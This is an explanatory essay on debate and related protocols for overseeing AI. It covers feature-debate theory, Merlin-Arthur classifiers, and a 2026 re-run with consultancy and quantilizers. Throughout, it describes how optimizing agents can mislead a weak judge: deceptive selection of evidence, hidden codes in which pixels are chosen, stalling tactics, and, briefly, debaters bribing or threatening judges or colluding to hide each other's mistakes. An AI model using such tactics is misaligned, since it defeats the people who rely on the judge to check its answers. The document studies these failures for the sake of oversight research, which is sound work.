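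This failure comes from limiting the debaters to revealing features. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study debates where the debaters can also make claims about intermediate results and challenge each other's claims. The judge must then read at least about log₂ n bits to answer a question that depends on all n bits of an input, and a few more than that are enough for the odd-or-even question. For a million-bit input, that is around 20 bits.

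Finally, suppose every pixel is dark, and the question is whether any pixel is bright. Before the game, the judge gives "yes" a probability of 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰. The debaters can only reveal dark pixels, and revealing four lowers the probability to 1 − 1/2⁹⁶. The judge remains almost certain that some pixel is bright, which is false, so the error is almost 1.

If a single pixel were bright, one reveal would prove it, but proving that none is bright requires revealing all 100. Kovařík and Carey call a question unfair when one side needs a much longer argument than the other. In their example, which is the reverse of this one, a debater must reveal every feature in a set to prove that all of them are on, while the opponent only has to avoid helping.

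The model's judge does worse than it needs to in the all-dark case because it ignores who chose the reveals and why. If someone insisted that a picture contained a bright pixel but showed only dark ones, most people would suspect that there was no bright pixel. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) analyses games with a judge who knows the restrictions on what each debater can do and can take them into account when picking a winner. Such a judge might judge the dark picture correctly, but it would still learn nothing about odd or even from four genuine pixels.

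### Why a digit is easier

Recognising a digit is most like estimating the share of bright pixels, because many pixels each contribute a little. It is very different from the odd-or-even question, since a 5 with one changed pixel is still a 5. It slightly resembles the all-dark case, since showing that a 5 isn't an 8 requires proving that a stroke is missing.

The big difference is that the pixels of a digit are strongly correlated. A bright pixel is usually part of a stroke, so its neighbours are probably bright too, and the stroke makes some digits more likely than others. Four pixels can therefore carry information about hundreds of hidden ones. If all 100 pixels of a picture had to be the same colour, revealing one would answer all three questions.

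Correlation isn't enough to make a debate work, though. Suppose two kinds of picture are equally common, and each pixel is bright with probability 0.7 in one kind and 0.3 in the other. From four random pixels, a judge that guesses on ties would name the right kind about 78% of the time. In a debate, one side reveals two bright pixels and the other reveals two dark ones. These cancel, so the judge is right only 50% of the time. Although the pixels are informative, the debate is worse than a random sample because both sides have equally strong evidence to show.

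Digits are better suited to debate because a pixel's position matters and the two sides' best pixels differ in strength. In the debate over the handwritten 5, Bob's pixels at the top right are much stronger evidence than Alice's on the bottom curve. Four random pixels would often miss the top right, so letting the debaters choose helps the judge here.

### Independent evidence

Kovařík and Carey can calculate the exact result of such a contest when the question is whether a hidden fact X is true and the features are independent evidence about X. Independent here means that once we know whether X is true, no feature carries information about any other. In a precommitted debate over a 5, for example, X could be "this is a 5", with "this is a 6" as the only alternative.

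The judge's belief is easiest to follow as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that X is true divided by the probability that it is false. Feature j then adds a fixed amount:

evⱼ = log( P(wⱼ | X true) / P(wⱼ | X false) )

A positive value supports X and a negative value counts against it. Since the values add up, each debater should reveal its N strongest pieces of evidence. The opponent's moves don't change which pieces those are, so going second brings no advantage and optimal play leads to only one result. In log-odds, that result is the starting belief, plus the total strength of the N strongest pieces for X, minus the total strength of the N strongest against it.

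As an example with made-up numbers, suppose each pixel Bob reveals is eight times as likely to be lit in a 5 as in a 6, and each pixel Alice reveals is 1.5 times as likely to be lit in a 6 as in a 5. If the two digits start out equally likely and each player reveals three pixels, the odds become 8³ to 1.5³, or about 150 to 1, in favour of the 5.

The strongest few pieces of evidence can still favor the wrong answer. Suppose 60 pixels each double the odds of the truth, while two pixels each multiply the odds of a falsehood by ten. After two reveals per side, the odds favor the falsehood by 100 to 4. If the judge saw every pixel, the odds would overwhelmingly favor the truth. The judge's error in log-odds is always the difference between the evidence that each side has left unrevealed, so a side with a few strong pieces of evidence does well in a short debate against a side with many weaker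 ones.

Independence also allows the judge to end the debate early. If the debaters reveal their strongest evidence first, a debater's reveals never get stronger. The judge can therefore stop once the losing side couldn't catch up even if all its remaining reveals were as strong as its latest one. If the judge also knows how many features matter in total, it can use the same reasoning to bound how far the full evidence could still move its belief.

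The independence assumption does not hold for handwriting. Even once we know that a digit is a 5, two neighbouring pixels on the same stroke tend to be lit together, so the second adds little evidence to the first. A judge that added up the evidence from each pixel separately would count the same evidence twice, and a liar could exploit this by revealing a cluster of pixels. The network in the 2018 experiment takes in all its pixels at once, so it could have learned to discount neighbours.

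### Limited bandwidth

In the other special case, the judge can take in only a little information at a time. Each feature is a number written in binary, and each reveal shows only its next digit. The judge learns from the first digit whether the feature is in the upper or lower half of its range, and each further digit halves the remaining interval.

Kovařík and Carey also assume that everyone knows in advance how much each feature matters, and that this falls by half from one feature to the next. More exactly, changing feature i across its whole range moves f by at most c/2ⁱ, for some constant c. A debater can then guarantee a good approximation by revealing digits of the features in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on, whatever the opponent does. After n(n + 1)/2 reveals per side, the error is at most

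c · (n + 2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

Ten reveals per side bring the error below 0.19c, and 55 bring it below 0.006c. The paper states the bound as c/2^⌊√N⌋ for N reveals per side, where ⌊√N⌋ is √N rounded down. This bound is slightly too strong for some short debates because the last line of the proof contains a mistake, but the earlier steps support the formula given here.

A short debate can be approximately right without showing everything, provided the unseen details are known to matter less. Revealing a picture from coarse to fine, with the overall brightness of large areas first and small details later, might meet this condition. The pixel game doesn't meet it, because no pixel is known in advance to matter more than another. When the question is what share of the 100 pixels is bright, they all matter equally.

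### Stalling and confusing the judge

Some questions let a debater make the opponent waste reveals. Kovařík and Carey construct a case with an unlikely problem that would make the answer 0, and an equally unlikely fix that would cancel it. At first the judge ignores both. When the liar reveals the problem, the judge's belief drops to 0, and the honest player has to use a reveal to show the fix.

The passport objection in the holiday debate uses up one of Bob's turns in the same way. If the fix had several parts that each needed a reveal, one objection would use up several of the honest player's turns. A liar with enough such objections can keep the debate on them until the judge runs out of patience.

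A debater can also take advantage of a judge whose belief swings wildly. Suppose all the pixels in the 100-pixel picture are bright, but the judge expects only one in a thousand to be, and the question is whether the number of bright pixels in the top half is odd. Each reveal from the top half then swings the judge's belief that the number is odd between about 5% and 95%, because the judge always expects the remaining pixels to be dark. Whoever moves last can decide the outcome by revealing a pixel from the top half to flip the belief or one from the bottom half to preserve it.

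Swapping the order of play would expose this problem immediately. In the earlier examples with two reveals per side, the swap would show nothing wrong, because the result is the same whoever goes first.

An all-bright picture is extremely improbable under the judge's expectations, but those expectations may be wrong, so the case may be more than bad luck. Kovařík and Carey warn that a biased judge could run into these failures on ordinary questions. A sparse judge trained on one style of handwriting and then shown another would be biased in this way.

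### What the model leaves out

Kovařík and Carey list several differences between their model and realistic debates. Real debaters may play badly, so a stronger debater can win from the weaker side, and a losing debater may complicate matters on purpose, hoping to get lucky. Debaters may also bribe or threaten the judge, which only works if the judge believes them. If the rewards are not strictly zero-sum, the debaters may agree to keep quiet about each other's mistakes. It is also unclear which real debates have independent evidence, or details that reliably matter less and less.

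They consider the most important omission to be that debaters cannot make claims about anything larger than a feature. In an argument over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, one debater might say that a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other that it is the collar of a white cat. Each claim commits the debater to further facts about the picture, and the opponent can question these until they reach a pixel that the judge can check. In feature debate, the debaters can only show that a pixel is brown, and the judge has to work out alone what that implies about the animal.

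Later theory gives debaters this ability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, describes a protocol in which debaters break claims into smaller ones, and proves that honesty is the best strategy on each question. Settling a count by repeatedly halving the disputed range is a simple case of this.

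## Do the chosen pixels carry meaning? Merlin-Arthur classifiers

In feature debate, the judge treats the revealed features as if nobody had chosen them. A judge that learns from chosen pixels can make a different mistake by inferring the answer from which pixels were chosen and ignoring what they show.

Suppose someone trains two networks together to tell cat photographs from dog photographs. One network, the selector, sees the whole photograph and reveals one pixel, and the other, the judge, names the animal. The networks could learn a code in which revealing the top-left pixel means "cat" and revealing the bottom-right pixel means "dog". Every photograph has both pixels, and their colours give almost no information about the animal. The judge would still be right every time, without having learned anything about cats or dogs. The rule against false reveals doesn't prevent this, because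 every revealed pixel is genuine.

Such a code can arise without anyone planning it, because training rewards both networks for correct answers and a code is an easy way to get them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) examined existing methods that train a network to pick out the parts of an input that matter for a prediction. It found that these methods can encode the prediction in their choice of parts, and it tested them on MNIST and chest X-rays.

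The choice of which features to show can also reveal the values of hidden features. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) calls this feature leakage and gives an example where the label is the sum of two independent numbers. Predicting the sum perfectly should require both numbers, but a selector can make this possible while hiding 62.5% of them. If each number is 0 or 1, it can show nothing for 0 + 0, only the first number for 0 + 1, only the second for 1 + 0, and only the first for 1 + 1. The judge then sees something different in each case and can work out the sum, even though it never sees more than one number.

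Drawing conclusions from a debater's choice of pixels is sometimes reasonable. If a debater claims that a picture contains a bright pixel but shows only dark ones, the judge has reason to doubt the claim, because the debater would have shown a bright pixel if they could. The corner code, by contrast, works only because the selector and the judge both use it, and someone could also use it to mislead the judge.

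### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) adds such a person to the game. Its system has three players, two of whom, Merlin and Arthur, are named after a type of proof in complexity theory. Merlin sees the image and picks a feature, such as a small set of pixels, to help the classifier Arthur name the right class. Morgana sees the same image and picks a feature to make Arthur name a wrong one. Arthur sees only one feature at a time and doesn't know who sent it. He can answer "Don't know!" instead of naming a class.

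If Arthur and Merlin use the corner code, Morgana can reveal the bottom-right pixel of a cat photograph, and Arthur will call the cat a dog. To avoid this, Arthur has to answer "Don't know!" to both corner pixels, which makes the code useless to Merlin as well. Merlin then has to find features, such as part of a cat's ear, that Morgana can't find in photographs of the other animal.

Wäldchen and colleagues measure the result with two quantities:

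- Completeness is how often Arthur names the right class from Merlin's feature.
- Soundness is how often Morgana fails to make Arthur name a wrong class, either because he is still right or because he declines to answer.

Completeness and soundness can both be measured on ordinary test images, and each refers to whichever class Arthur does worse on. If Arthur trusts the corner code, his completeness is 100% but his soundness is zero. If he always declines, the values are reversed. To do well on both, he has to use something other than the code.

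### What the guarantee says

The aim is to show that Merlin's features are informative regardless of who chose them. Wäldchen and colleagues define a feature's precision as the share of all images containing it that belong to the same class as the image Merlin took it from. When cats and dogs are equally common, the colour of a corner pixel has a precision of about 50%. A feature that occurs only in cats has a precision of 100%.

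For a problem with two classes, they prove that Merlin's average precision is at least

1 − ε_c − (κ/α) ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) ε_s / B)

Here ε_c is the completeness error (1 minus completeness) and ε_s is the soundness error. B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one, so it is 1 if they are equally common. κ and α measure two things that could make a code hard to detect. κ measures a particular kind of correlation between features of the images, and α measures how well Morgana finds convincing features compared with Merlin.

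If both errors are 5% and κ, α and B are all 1, the average precision is at least 90%. With κ at 10, the guarantee falls to about 60%. With κ at 100, it falls to 11%, which is worthless because guessing gives 50%.

A bound on precision also gives a bound on information. Learning which of two equally common classes an image belongs to gives one bit of information. If p is the average precision, Merlin's features carry on average at least 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits about the class. For a precision of 90%, that is about 0.53 bits.

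### The assumption about correlated features

Wäldchen and colleagues call κ the asymmetric feature correlation. It is large when a set of features is spread over many images in one class but crowded into a few images in the other. They illustrate it with 14 pictures of fish and fruit:

- The first class has six pictures with one fish each, all different, and one picture containing all six fruits.
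- The second class has six pictures with one fruit each, all different, and one picture containing all six fish.

Merlin and Arthur can agree that a fish means the first class and a fruit means the second. This works for 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can exploit it only on the two crowded ones, so completeness and soundness are both 6/7. But each individual fish appears in one picture of each class, so seeing it leaves the two classes equally likely. Here κ is 6, and the formula guarantees a precision of at least 36%, consistent with the true value of 50%.

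The theory therefore has to assume that κ is small, and nobody knows how to check this for real images. κ can't exceed the number of possible features in an image, but this limit is too large to help when a feature can be any set of pixels, because there are more than 300 trillion ways to choose six pixels from an MNIST image.

Wäldchen and colleagues give two reasons to expect little trouble in practice. A code has to work on new images too, which rules out codes built on accidents of the training set. Merlin may also struggle to find a suitable set of features. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) proves that choosing the least informative features that still pass both tests is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it for every dataset unless P = NP. It also shows, under a further conjecture, that no fast algorithm can get close to the best deception in every case.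 Wäldchen cautions that this doesn't rule out deception. A problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy for a particular dataset, as it is for the fish and fruit.

The other assumption is that Morgana is roughly as good at searching as Merlin. Suppose the images in one class have only a few non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a certain total. Each image in the other class contains the same few pixels hidden among many others. Merlin can reveal every non-zero pixel of the sparse image. To fool Arthur with a crowded image, Morgana has to find a few numbers with the right total among many, which is known to be a hard problem. Arthur would then look sound even though a deception existed, because Morgana couldn't find it. Wäldchen and colleagues expect such cases to be rare if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's.

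### Tests on digits

They tested the bound on two pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. In one version, Merlin and Morgana were search algorithms that looked for the best pixels in each image. In another, they were neural networks trained to pick pixels. MNIST is simple enough that they could check precision directly by finding other images with the same feature. A feature that Merlin picked from one 4 appeared in 13 images, all 4s, and a feature from a 2 appeared in 16 images, all 2s.

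The measured precision was always above the bound, which supports the assumption that κ and α are moderate, at least for these digits. The bound was close to the measured value when Merlin could reveal many pixels, but much weaker when he could reveal only a few. One reason is that with few pixels, Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits, and the bound depends on the class he does worse on. So the guarantee is weakest for very small sets of pixels, which are the ones a pixel debate uses.

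In another test, Wäldchen and colleagues trained Merlin and Arthur without Morgana on the digits 1 to 5 and gradually reduced the number of pixels. Arthur's error rate stayed low even as the pixels became less informative, so part of his accuracy had to come from Merlin's choice of pixels. When they added Morgana and kept the soundness error below 5%, the signs that Merlin was using this choice as a code disappeared, and Arthur made more mistakes when he saw only a few pixels. High accuracy from a few pixels can therefore come partly from such a code.

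An experiment with census records showed what the code was. Arthur had to identify men from a single entry that Merlin revealed, and Merlin incurred a penalty for revealing the entry for sex. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin revealed education for men and working hours for women. When soundness had to be at least 90%, he revealed sex instead. With a larger penalty he stopped revealing it, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%.

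### From digits to photographs

In a follow-up, *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) tried the same game on harder images. When Merlin and Morgana chose pixels, the game worked well for computer-generated scenes of simple objects (CLEVR-Hans3) but badly for photographs. The researchers then let them choose from a list of concepts instead. For photographs, the concepts were many words and phrases. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, scored how well each one fitted the image, and Merlin could show Arthur 32 of these scores.

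The table gives the share of images that each system classified correctly. For the two versions of the game, this is Arthur's accuracy with Merlin's features.

| Images | Ordinary classifier | Game with pixels | Game with concepts | Concepts without a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 (3 classes) | 97.9% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 81.5% | 15.3% | 83.3% | 79.3% |
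| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.0% | 35.1% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| COCOLogic (classes defined by logical rules) | 65.8% | 42.6% | 75.4% | 70.1% |

Soundness was above 96% in every version of the game. This is less impressive for the pixel game on photographs, because an Arthur who often declines to answer is hard to fool.

Most of the improvement on photographs comes from the concepts. A classifier that used similar concepts without any game did nearly as well on CIFAR-100 and slightly better on ImageNet. Before Merlin chooses, CLIP has already scored how well concepts such as "coffee" or "handle" fit the picture. Arthur combines these scores but can't check them against the image, and neither Merlin nor Morgana can challenge them. This divides the task into parts that a person can read, but leaves the visual recognition to CLIP. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the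 quality of the concepts and that κ and α can't generally be estimated from data. They treat the theory as a motivation rather than something their experiments measure.

### A counterexample to debate

Arthur sees evidence from only one of Merlin or Morgana at a time, while the judge in a debate sees both sides' evidence together. Wäldchen and colleagues use a small example to show that seeing both together can make a code safe again.

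Each picture in the example has two pixels, written here as (left, right):

| Class A | Class B |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| (3, 4) | (5, 4) |
| (5, 6) | (7, 6) |
| (7, 8) | (1, 8) |

Every value appears once in each class, so a single pixel carries no information about the class. (In the paper, the last picture is (9, 8), which leaves the values 1 and 9 in only one class each. Changing the 9 to a 1 removes this flaw.)

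Merlin uses the corner code again, revealing the left pixel if the picture is in class A and the right pixel if it is in class B. Morgana also reveals a pixel, and Arthur sees both reveals without knowing who made which.

For the picture (3, 4) from class A, Merlin reveals the 3 on the left, which fits both (3, 4) and (3, 2). If Morgana also reveals the 3, or reveals nothing, Arthur sees only a left pixel and answers A according to the code. If she reveals the 4, he sees the whole picture, which is in class A. For (3, 2) from class B, Merlin reveals the 2 on the right. If Morgana repeats it, Arthur answers B according to the code. If she reveals the 3, he again sees the whole picture, which is in class B. The same reasoning covers the other six pictures, so Arthur is always right.

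In the paper's version of the strategy, Merlin reveals the smaller of the two values, and Arthur picks the picture with the largest total among those that fit what he sees. Both versions give the same choices and answers for the paper's pictures.

The code would fail in the Merlin-Arthur game because Morgana could reveal only the 4, and Arthur would see a right pixel and answer B. If he has to judge each pixel separately, he and Merlin can't get both the completeness error and the soundness error below one in three. In the debate, Morgana can't hide Merlin's pixel from Arthur, and anything she adds only helps him.

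This proves that a judge can win every debate even when no single revealed pixel is informative, so a guarantee like the one for Merlin-Arthur classifiers would need further assumptions about the judge or the images. But the example is only limited evidence against debate. When Morgana reveals the second pixel, Arthur has a good reason for his answer, because the two pixels together determine the class. He needs the code only when she repeats Merlin's pixel or passes. If each player had to reveal a new pixel, he would always see the whole image.

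Pixels also often mean little separately but a lot together, as the strokes of a digit do. A test that requires each pixel to be informative alone would reject much of the evidence people use to recognise a shape. The Merlin-Arthur guarantee avoids this problem by treating all the pixels Merlin sends as one feature.

### What this means for the MNIST game

The judge in the 2018 experiment had no code to use, because it learned only from random pixels and never from the games. It did learn from the positions of the pixels, but that isn't a code. Only non-black pixels could be revealed, so a pixel at the top right meant that the digit had ink there, no matter who revealed it or why.

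That judge is vulnerable because the players' searches led them to show it selections of pixels unlike its training data. Some of those selections are good evidence about the digit, but others may work only because the judge scores them oddly. Such selections rarely come up at random, so training would have done little to correct these errors. Both players could exploit them, and the results don't show whether the honest player won through good evidence or through the judge's errors.

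Training the judge on the reveals from the games, as the 2026 re-run did, makes such selections familiar to the judge but also lets it learn a code. The liar has a reason to break any simple code by making the reveals that signal the false label, but the example with two-pixel pictures shows that this doesn't always work.

### Pixels that convince only the classifier

Ordinary image classifiers can react strongly to pixels that mean nothing to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took classifiers trained on full CIFAR-10 images and hid the pixels that mattered least to each one until only 5% were left (about 51 of 1,024). One network classified about 92.5% of the full images correctly and did equally well on these remnants. When shown a random 5% of the pixels instead, it scored 10%, no better than guessing. Four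 people who looked at remnants like these named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with roughly 94% for people who see the full images.

The chosen pixels mostly worked only for the network that chose them. One network reached 94.8% accuracy on images reduced to its own chosen pixels, while a second network with the same design and training data reached only 25.8% on the same reduced images. On ImageNet, the pixels that were enough for a confident answer often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they were mainly on the plate and table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

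Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on the remnants alone, and these were about as accurate as networks trained on full images. They conclude that the remnants contain real statistical patterns common to the training and test images. But the original network chose the pixels to support its own prediction, which was usually correct, so the new networks could have inferred the answer from which pixels were chosen. Networks trained on random pixels, which can't reveal the answer this way, reached only 50% to 54% accuracy. That is far better than guessing, so even random pixels contain a good deal of information. The higher accuracy with chosen pixels could come from more informative pixels, from the answer being encoded in the choice, or from both.

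The sparse MNIST judge is probably less prone to this problem than these classifiers, which had never seen an image with most of its pixels missing. Carter and colleagues found that a network needed more pixels to be confident when a fifth of the pixels were randomly hidden during training and testing, and the judge trained with nearly all of them hidden. Averaging several networks also raised the number of pixels needed. A direct test would show the debaters' six pixels to a second judge, trained separately on random pixels. If it preferred the true digit about as often as the first judge did, the pixels would be evidence about the digit and not just about how one network responds.

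## The 2026 re-run with a single-agent comparison and trained judges

The August 2026 re-run of the game, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, adds a consultant and judges that learn from the games. It is a post on the forum LessWrong, not a peer-reviewed paper. Others can check the figures because the code, saved results and trained judges are public on GitHub (account emparu), and the judge's raw predictions are on Hugging Face (account eruzak).

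### Four cells out of 36

The researchers shrank each image and divided it into 36 cells. The judge saw four of them, and the program set every other pixel to zero. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells from 36, few enough to run a small judge on all of them for each of the 10,000 test images. With a frozen judge, the program could therefore find perfect play by checking every possible game. Unlike in 2018 and 2019, a weak search can't explain the results.

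The players may reveal any cell, including an empty one, so unlike in 2018 they can try to show that a stroke is missing. On ordinary digits, this may help less than it seems to, because black background and hidden cells both have the value zero. If the judge receives only pixel values, it can't tell a revealed empty cell from a hidden one.

The images come from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and each collection also appears in a "whitened" version. Whitening gives all ten classes the same average image and removes the correlations between pixels within each class, so a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values, does no better than guessing. The judge has to use patterns more complicated than a simple cue such as brightness in the middle of the picture.

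However, whitening may leave traces of the class in the picture, because the transformation is different for each class and the researchers used the labels of the test images to compute it. A small network given full images classifies whitened digits slightly more accurately than ordinary ones (99.7% against 99.2%) and whitened clothes much more accurately (97.0% against 90.5%). The whitened versions are useful for testing how the games behave when the cues are different, but they are a poor guide to ordinary perception.

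The researchers report two kinds of accuracy. Selection accuracy is how often the first agent commits to the true label. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's top label is the true one after the reveals. The researchers treat selection accuracy as the main measure because people would use a trained agent's answers without holding a debate each time.

### How an agent arrives at its label

In 2018, one player always defended the true digit. In the re-run, the first agent has access to the judge's response to every mask and claims whichever label will score best, whether or not it is true. In 2019, the Safety Camp team wanted to measure which answer an agent would choose if it played well, but lacked the resources. The re-run comes close to measuring that.

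Write p(a | M) for the probability that the judge gives to label a when it sees mask M. Three ways of choosing a label differ only in what they do with these probabilities:

- The random-mask ensemble gives each label the average of p(a | M) over all masks.
- Consultancy gives each label the maximum of p(a | M) over all masks.
- A two-turn debate gives each label the value max over S, min over T of p(a | S and T), where S is the pair of cells that the first agent reveals and T is the pair that the opponent reveals in reply.

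In each case the answer is the label with the highest value. The re-run also includes a four-turn debate in which the players alternate, one cell per turn.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the picture is a 4. Averaged over all masks, the judge gives 4 a probability of 0.5 and 9 a probability of 0.2, so the ensemble answers 4. But the best single mask for 4 raises its probability to 0.990, while one unusual mask raises that of 9 to 0.995, so the consultant claims 9 and shows that mask. In a debate, the agent controls only two of the four cells. If the opponent's two cells can lower the probability of 9 to 0.1 but that of 4 only to 0.3, the agent does better by claiming 4.

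### Results with the frozen judge

The table gives results for three of the six image sets. The consultancy and debate columns show selection accuracy under perfect play, with four turns in the debate. The last column is for a network that has the same design as the judge but sees the whole image.

| Images | One random mask | Random-mask ensemble | Consultancy | Debate | Full image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
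| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |

Debate beats consultancy on all six image sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 points. The consultant's failures are surprising because it can see the whole image and choose the best of 58,905 masks. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, its claims were right 50.6% of the time, less often than the judge's own guess from one random mask (55.6%).

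The results are less favourable to debate when measured by the accuracy of the judge's own top label. On MNIST, that label was right 89.9% of the time after a four-turn debate and 90.4% after consultancy. On CIFAR-10, debate led only slightly, by 42.9% to 40.9%. Judge accuracy is lower than selection accuracy in debates because half of the cells the judge sees come from an opponent that tries to lower the judge's confidence in the claim.

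The researchers also checked whether four cells could in principle be enough. For each image, they looked for the mask that made the judge most confident in the full-image network's answer. With these masks, the judge was right 99.2% of the time on MNIST and 70.2% on CIFAR-10, almost as often as the full-image network. They take the gap between this accuracy and the accuracy with a random mask as the amount that good selection could add.

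This ceiling is generous because a selector who already knows the answer has many masks to choose from, and can get the judge to agree even when the four cells aren't good evidence. Often there is also a mask that leads the judge to a wrong answer. On 28% of whitened digits, the most persuasive mask of all supported a false label.

### Why the ensemble changes the reading of the 2018 result

A judge that classifies 60.6% of random masks correctly can classify 93.5% of images correctly when its predictions are averaged over each image's masks, because its mistakes are spread across different wrong labels. It might mistake one mask of a 4 for a 9, another for a 7 and another for a 1, but still label most of them 4. Averaging fails only when the masks of an image tend to produce the same wrong label.

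On MNIST, debate raised accuracy from 60.6% for one random mask to 95.3%, a gain of 34.7 points. Averaging alone, with no opponent and no one selecting evidence, accounts for 32.9 of those points. On CIFAR-10, averaging did slightly better than debate.

This matters for the 2018 result, where accuracy rose from 59.4% with a single random mask to 88.9% in games whose players had examined the whole image. A fairer baseline would be another method that uses the whole image to pick a label. Nobody computed an ensemble for the 2018 judge, so we don't know how much of the gain averaging would have matched, but the re-run makes it plausible that it would have matched most of it.

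Each look in the ensemble is still limited to four cells, but the 58,905 masks together show the judge the whole image, so one could object that the ensemble gives up the premise of the game. The judge needs far fewer masks than that, though. In a later test with a different judge on whitened Fashion-MNIST, 256 random masks gave 64.4% and the full set gave 64.6%. The debaters do query the judge on every mask before they move.

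The ensemble also provides some evidence about whether perception can be broken into pieces. It is a very crude form of amplification, in which a weak judge answers the same question about many fragments and the program averages the answers. For digits, this recovers most of the full-image network's performance. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it scores more than 20 points below that network, presumably because much of the information lies in how distant parts fit together, which no single four-cell fragment shows.

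### Quantilizers, a dial between random and optimal

The consultant does badly because it searches so hard. To see how accuracy depends on the strength of the search, the researchers used quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a trusted way of choosing at random, ranks the options by how good they look, and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, the choice is purely random, and as q shrinks towards zero, the choice approaches full optimisation.

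*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal with a heap of apples, only one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely to be safe, but an agent that optimises as hard as possible may end up choosing from only bad apples. A quantilizer never makes any option more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted random choice. Suppose one mask in 10,000 fools the judge badly. A consultant that picks at random from its top 1% of masks would show such a mask at most about 1% of the time, while one that always picks the best mask might show it every time.

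For each label, the consultant in these experiments takes the k masks that score best for it and averages the judge's probability over them. It then claims the label with the highest average, so the label is not random, and shows one of that label's k masks at random. This is ordinary consultancy when k is 1 and the random-mask ensemble when k is 58,905. The debaters similarly choose at random from their k best moves on each turn. When k is at its maximum, debate and consultancy therefore give the same label.

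The researchers call this end "zero capability", although the agent there still needs the judge's average over the whole image and only its choice of evidence is random. They also note that their quantilized players predict the rest of the game perfectly and are imprecise only in choosing their own moves, so they are not much like weak human players.

As the dial moved towards full optimisation, the consultant's selection accuracy fell on all six image sets. It dropped by 3.1 points on MNIST, 22.8 on whitened MNIST and 21.9 on whitened Fashion-MNIST. The consultant never scored more than 0.17 points above its accuracy at the random end. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly level and finished between 4.0 points below the ensemble's and 1.8 points above it.

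The comparison changes when each method uses its best setting and both debaters are equally strong. Debate then led in selection accuracy on all six sets, but by less than one point on four of them and by at most 2.9 points. Consultancy led in judge accuracy on four of the six, with a fairly large lead on whitened MNIST, where it scored 79.5% to debate's 75.8%.

However, that best setting would be hard to find without the true labels. Debate needs no such tuning here, since its selection accuracy hardly depends on how hard the agents optimise. This could matter a good deal in practice, because training a powerful system tends to push it towards whatever the judge scores highest.

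### What the opponent contributes

The researchers conclude that with a frozen judge, the opponent acts mostly as a regularizer, which keeps an optimiser away from extreme solutions. The judge learned from random masks and is confidently wrong about a few rare ones. A consultant can choose one of these masks directly. In a debate, the first agent controls only two of the four cells it would need, and the opponent will not supply the other two. The agent therefore has to choose a label that scores well whatever the opponent adds, which is usually the label that also scores well on average.

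This could still be refutation, with Bob breaking up the odd set of cells that Alice's false claim depends on. But a real refutation should also help on images where the judge's average opinion is wrong, so debate should clearly beat the ensemble on them. It led by 1.8 points on MNIST and 1.1 on whitened Fashion-MNIST at full strength, but fell behind on both versions of CIFAR-10. With 10,000 images, a 1.8-point lead is too large to be chance, so the opponent probably adds something, though not much.

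Games between unequal players support the same conclusion. A stronger opponent made the first agent's label slightly more accurate on all six image sets with two turns, and on five of six with four turns. It also made the judge's own top label less accurate. The threat of a challenge improves the first agent's claim, but the cells the opponent reveals make the judge's task harder.

The ensemble is such a strong baseline partly because random pieces of these images are informative, which the researchers expect to be unusual. Random lines from a book rarely help to answer a specific question about it, and a judge who reads many such lines may be wrong in the same way every time. When random evidence is nearly worthless, averaging helps little, and an agent that selects evidence would help more. The experiment does not show whether an opponent would then be more useful too.

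### Three ways to score a debate

With a frozen judge, the opponent defends no label and only tries to lower the judge's confidence in the first agent's claim. For the experiments with trained judges, the researchers compared this rule with two others. Let a be the first agent's label, b the opponent's, and p the judge's probability after all four reveals. The first agent tries to maximize its payoff, and the opponent tries to minimize the first agent's payoff.

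| Rule | When the opponent names a label | First agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | never | p(a) |
| Symmetric | right after the first agent, before any reveal | p(a) − p(b) |
| Late claim | after all the reveals | p(a) − p(b) |

Under the asymmetric rule, the opponent can cast doubt on a correct answer without offering a better one, so the judge may end up with too little confidence in good claims.

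The symmetric rule makes the opponent claim a label too, which creates a different problem. Suppose the picture is an obvious 5 and the first agent claims 5. Any other label would lose, so the opponent's best choice is also to claim 5. The payoff is then p(5) − p(5), which is zero whichever cells the players reveal. Neither player has a reason to choose one cell over another, so the judge effectively sees four random cells.

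The late-claim rule is meant to prevent this. The opponent can still agree, but only after the evidence has been revealed and 5 is the leading digit. Until then, the first agent has to reveal cells that favour 5, and the opponent looks for cells that would put another digit ahead.

The researchers advise against forbidding the two sides from giving the same answer, though this would be simpler, because with open-ended questions it is often unclear whether two answers differ. The 2018 game avoided this problem by assigning the players different digits, which is possible only when someone already knows the correct digit.

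### Training the judge on the games

The researchers also trained new judges on the games themselves, so that a judge could learn how the players choose their evidence. At each step, the agents work out their best play against the current judge, the judge sees the resulting cells, and the program adjusts it to give the true label a higher probability. Written as a formula, the judge's settings θ should minimise the average over all images of

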